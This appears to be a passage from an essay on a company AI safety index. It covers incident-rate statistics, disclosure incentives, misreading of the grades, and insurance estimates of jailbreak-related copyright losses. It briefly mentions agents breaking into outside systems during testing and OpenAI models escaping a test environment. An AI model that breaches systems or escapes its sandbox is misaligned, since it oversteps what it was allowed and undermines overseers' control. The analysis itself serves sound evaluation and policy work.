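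The index's grades for information sharing fit this reading. Anthropic has a B+, OpenAI has a B-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each have a D or D-. If an agent at one of the last three companies had broken into an outside system during a test, the public might well not have heard about it.

The incidents show that a high rank doesn't rule out serious failures, but they give very little evidence about whether the ranking order is wrong. Someone who moved from Anthropic to Mistral because of these incidents would be treating a lack of reports about Mistral as evidence of safety.

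### What an incident rate would take

Comparing companies would require the number of incidents per unit of use. The unit could be an hour of agent access to tools, with separate rates for testing, internal use and customers' work. Everyone would have to count incidents the same way, which is hard because an attack involving hundreds of agents could count as one incident or as hundreds.

An auditor could stage incidents to estimate how many real ones each company misses. If a company's monitoring catches 16 of 20 staged breaches, it probably notices about 80% of real ones of the same kind, and the auditor can divide the reported rate by 0.8. Real incidents may be harder to notice than staged ones, so the corrected rate may still be too low.

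Even perfect records would take time to separate two companies. If one has twice the incident rate of the other and both have equal use, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires

$$T = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2(\lambda + 2\lambda)}{(2\lambda - \lambda)^2} \approx \frac{23.5}{\lambda}$$

hours at each company. That is enough for the safer one to have about 24 incidents and the other about 47. A handful of disclosures can't settle the question. For a company with no incidents at all, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about $3/T$, so 3 million clean hours would show only that it has fewer than one incident per million hours.

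None of the leaderboards or ratings discussed here publishes the rate of incidents in use. AI companies have logs of what their agents did, so each could calculate a rate for the incidents it has noticed. But the companies don't share a definition of an incident, and outsiders can't check the result.

The index also gives companies mixed incentives to disclose. Reporting a serious incident should help a company under "Serious Incident Reporting", in the information-sharing domain, and hurt it under "Major Safety Incidents & Response", in current harms. If the indicators in each domain were weighted equally, the first would make up 1.7% of the overall score and the second 1.9%, so the two effects might roughly cancel out. Reviewers could improve the incentive by grading the second indicator mainly on how well the company responded. They gave Alibaba credit for having "properly addressed" its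 incident.

### How people use the ratings

People easily mistake company grades for judgements about models. Mistral, which received a failing grade in the index, complained to Axios in defence of its open models, but four of the index's six domains assess the company's frameworks, governance, information sharing and plans for extreme risks. Those domains cover things that customers can't change by adding a filter to an open model, such as Mistral's whistleblowing policy. The institute encourages the confusion by writing in its own summary that Mistral "scored dead last on safety".

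Some journalists are more careful. eWeek wrote that the index is more useful for judging a vendor's governance than for ranking products, and that a strong disclosure score doesn't show how well a model will resist attacks in a particular deployment. It advised buyers to ask vendors for current test results, independent tests, procedures for handling incidents, monitoring after release and explanations for any weakened commitments. It also cited the escape of OpenAI's models as a reason to test the security of the test environment along with the model.

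Companies can use high scores in their marketing, and one of the index's reviewers criticised companies for "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences in the largest risks are marginal. On existential safety, the highest grade is a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI share, and either could truthfully advertise it as the top score.

The institute describes the index as a resource for legislators and asks regulators how to make it more useful. Legislation has also had some influence on the index, whose grading sheets list provisions from AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as background for the reviewers. A law that required a minimum grade would be a mistake. Outsiders can't see how much each indicator counted, so a company that lost a contract over a D+ would find it hard to challenge the grade.

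Insurers need to estimate expected losses in money, and a benchmark result is only one input. For example, Yu and colleagues estimate the losses from copyright claims against a medium-sized service that runs on GPT-4 Turbo. They multiply the model's failure rate on HarmBench's copyright requests (0.6%) by the share of queries that look like jailbreaks (1%), the share of failures that lead to legal action (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591. The result, about $13,600 a year, is probably too high because most jailbreaks have nothing to do with copyright.

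A model with half the failure rate would save this service about $6,800 a year. If 2% of failures ended in court instead of 0.2%, the expected loss would rise to $136,000. No leaderboard measures how often failures end in court. An insurer would learn more from the service's own records of complaints and claims, and could offer a lower premium to customers who share them.
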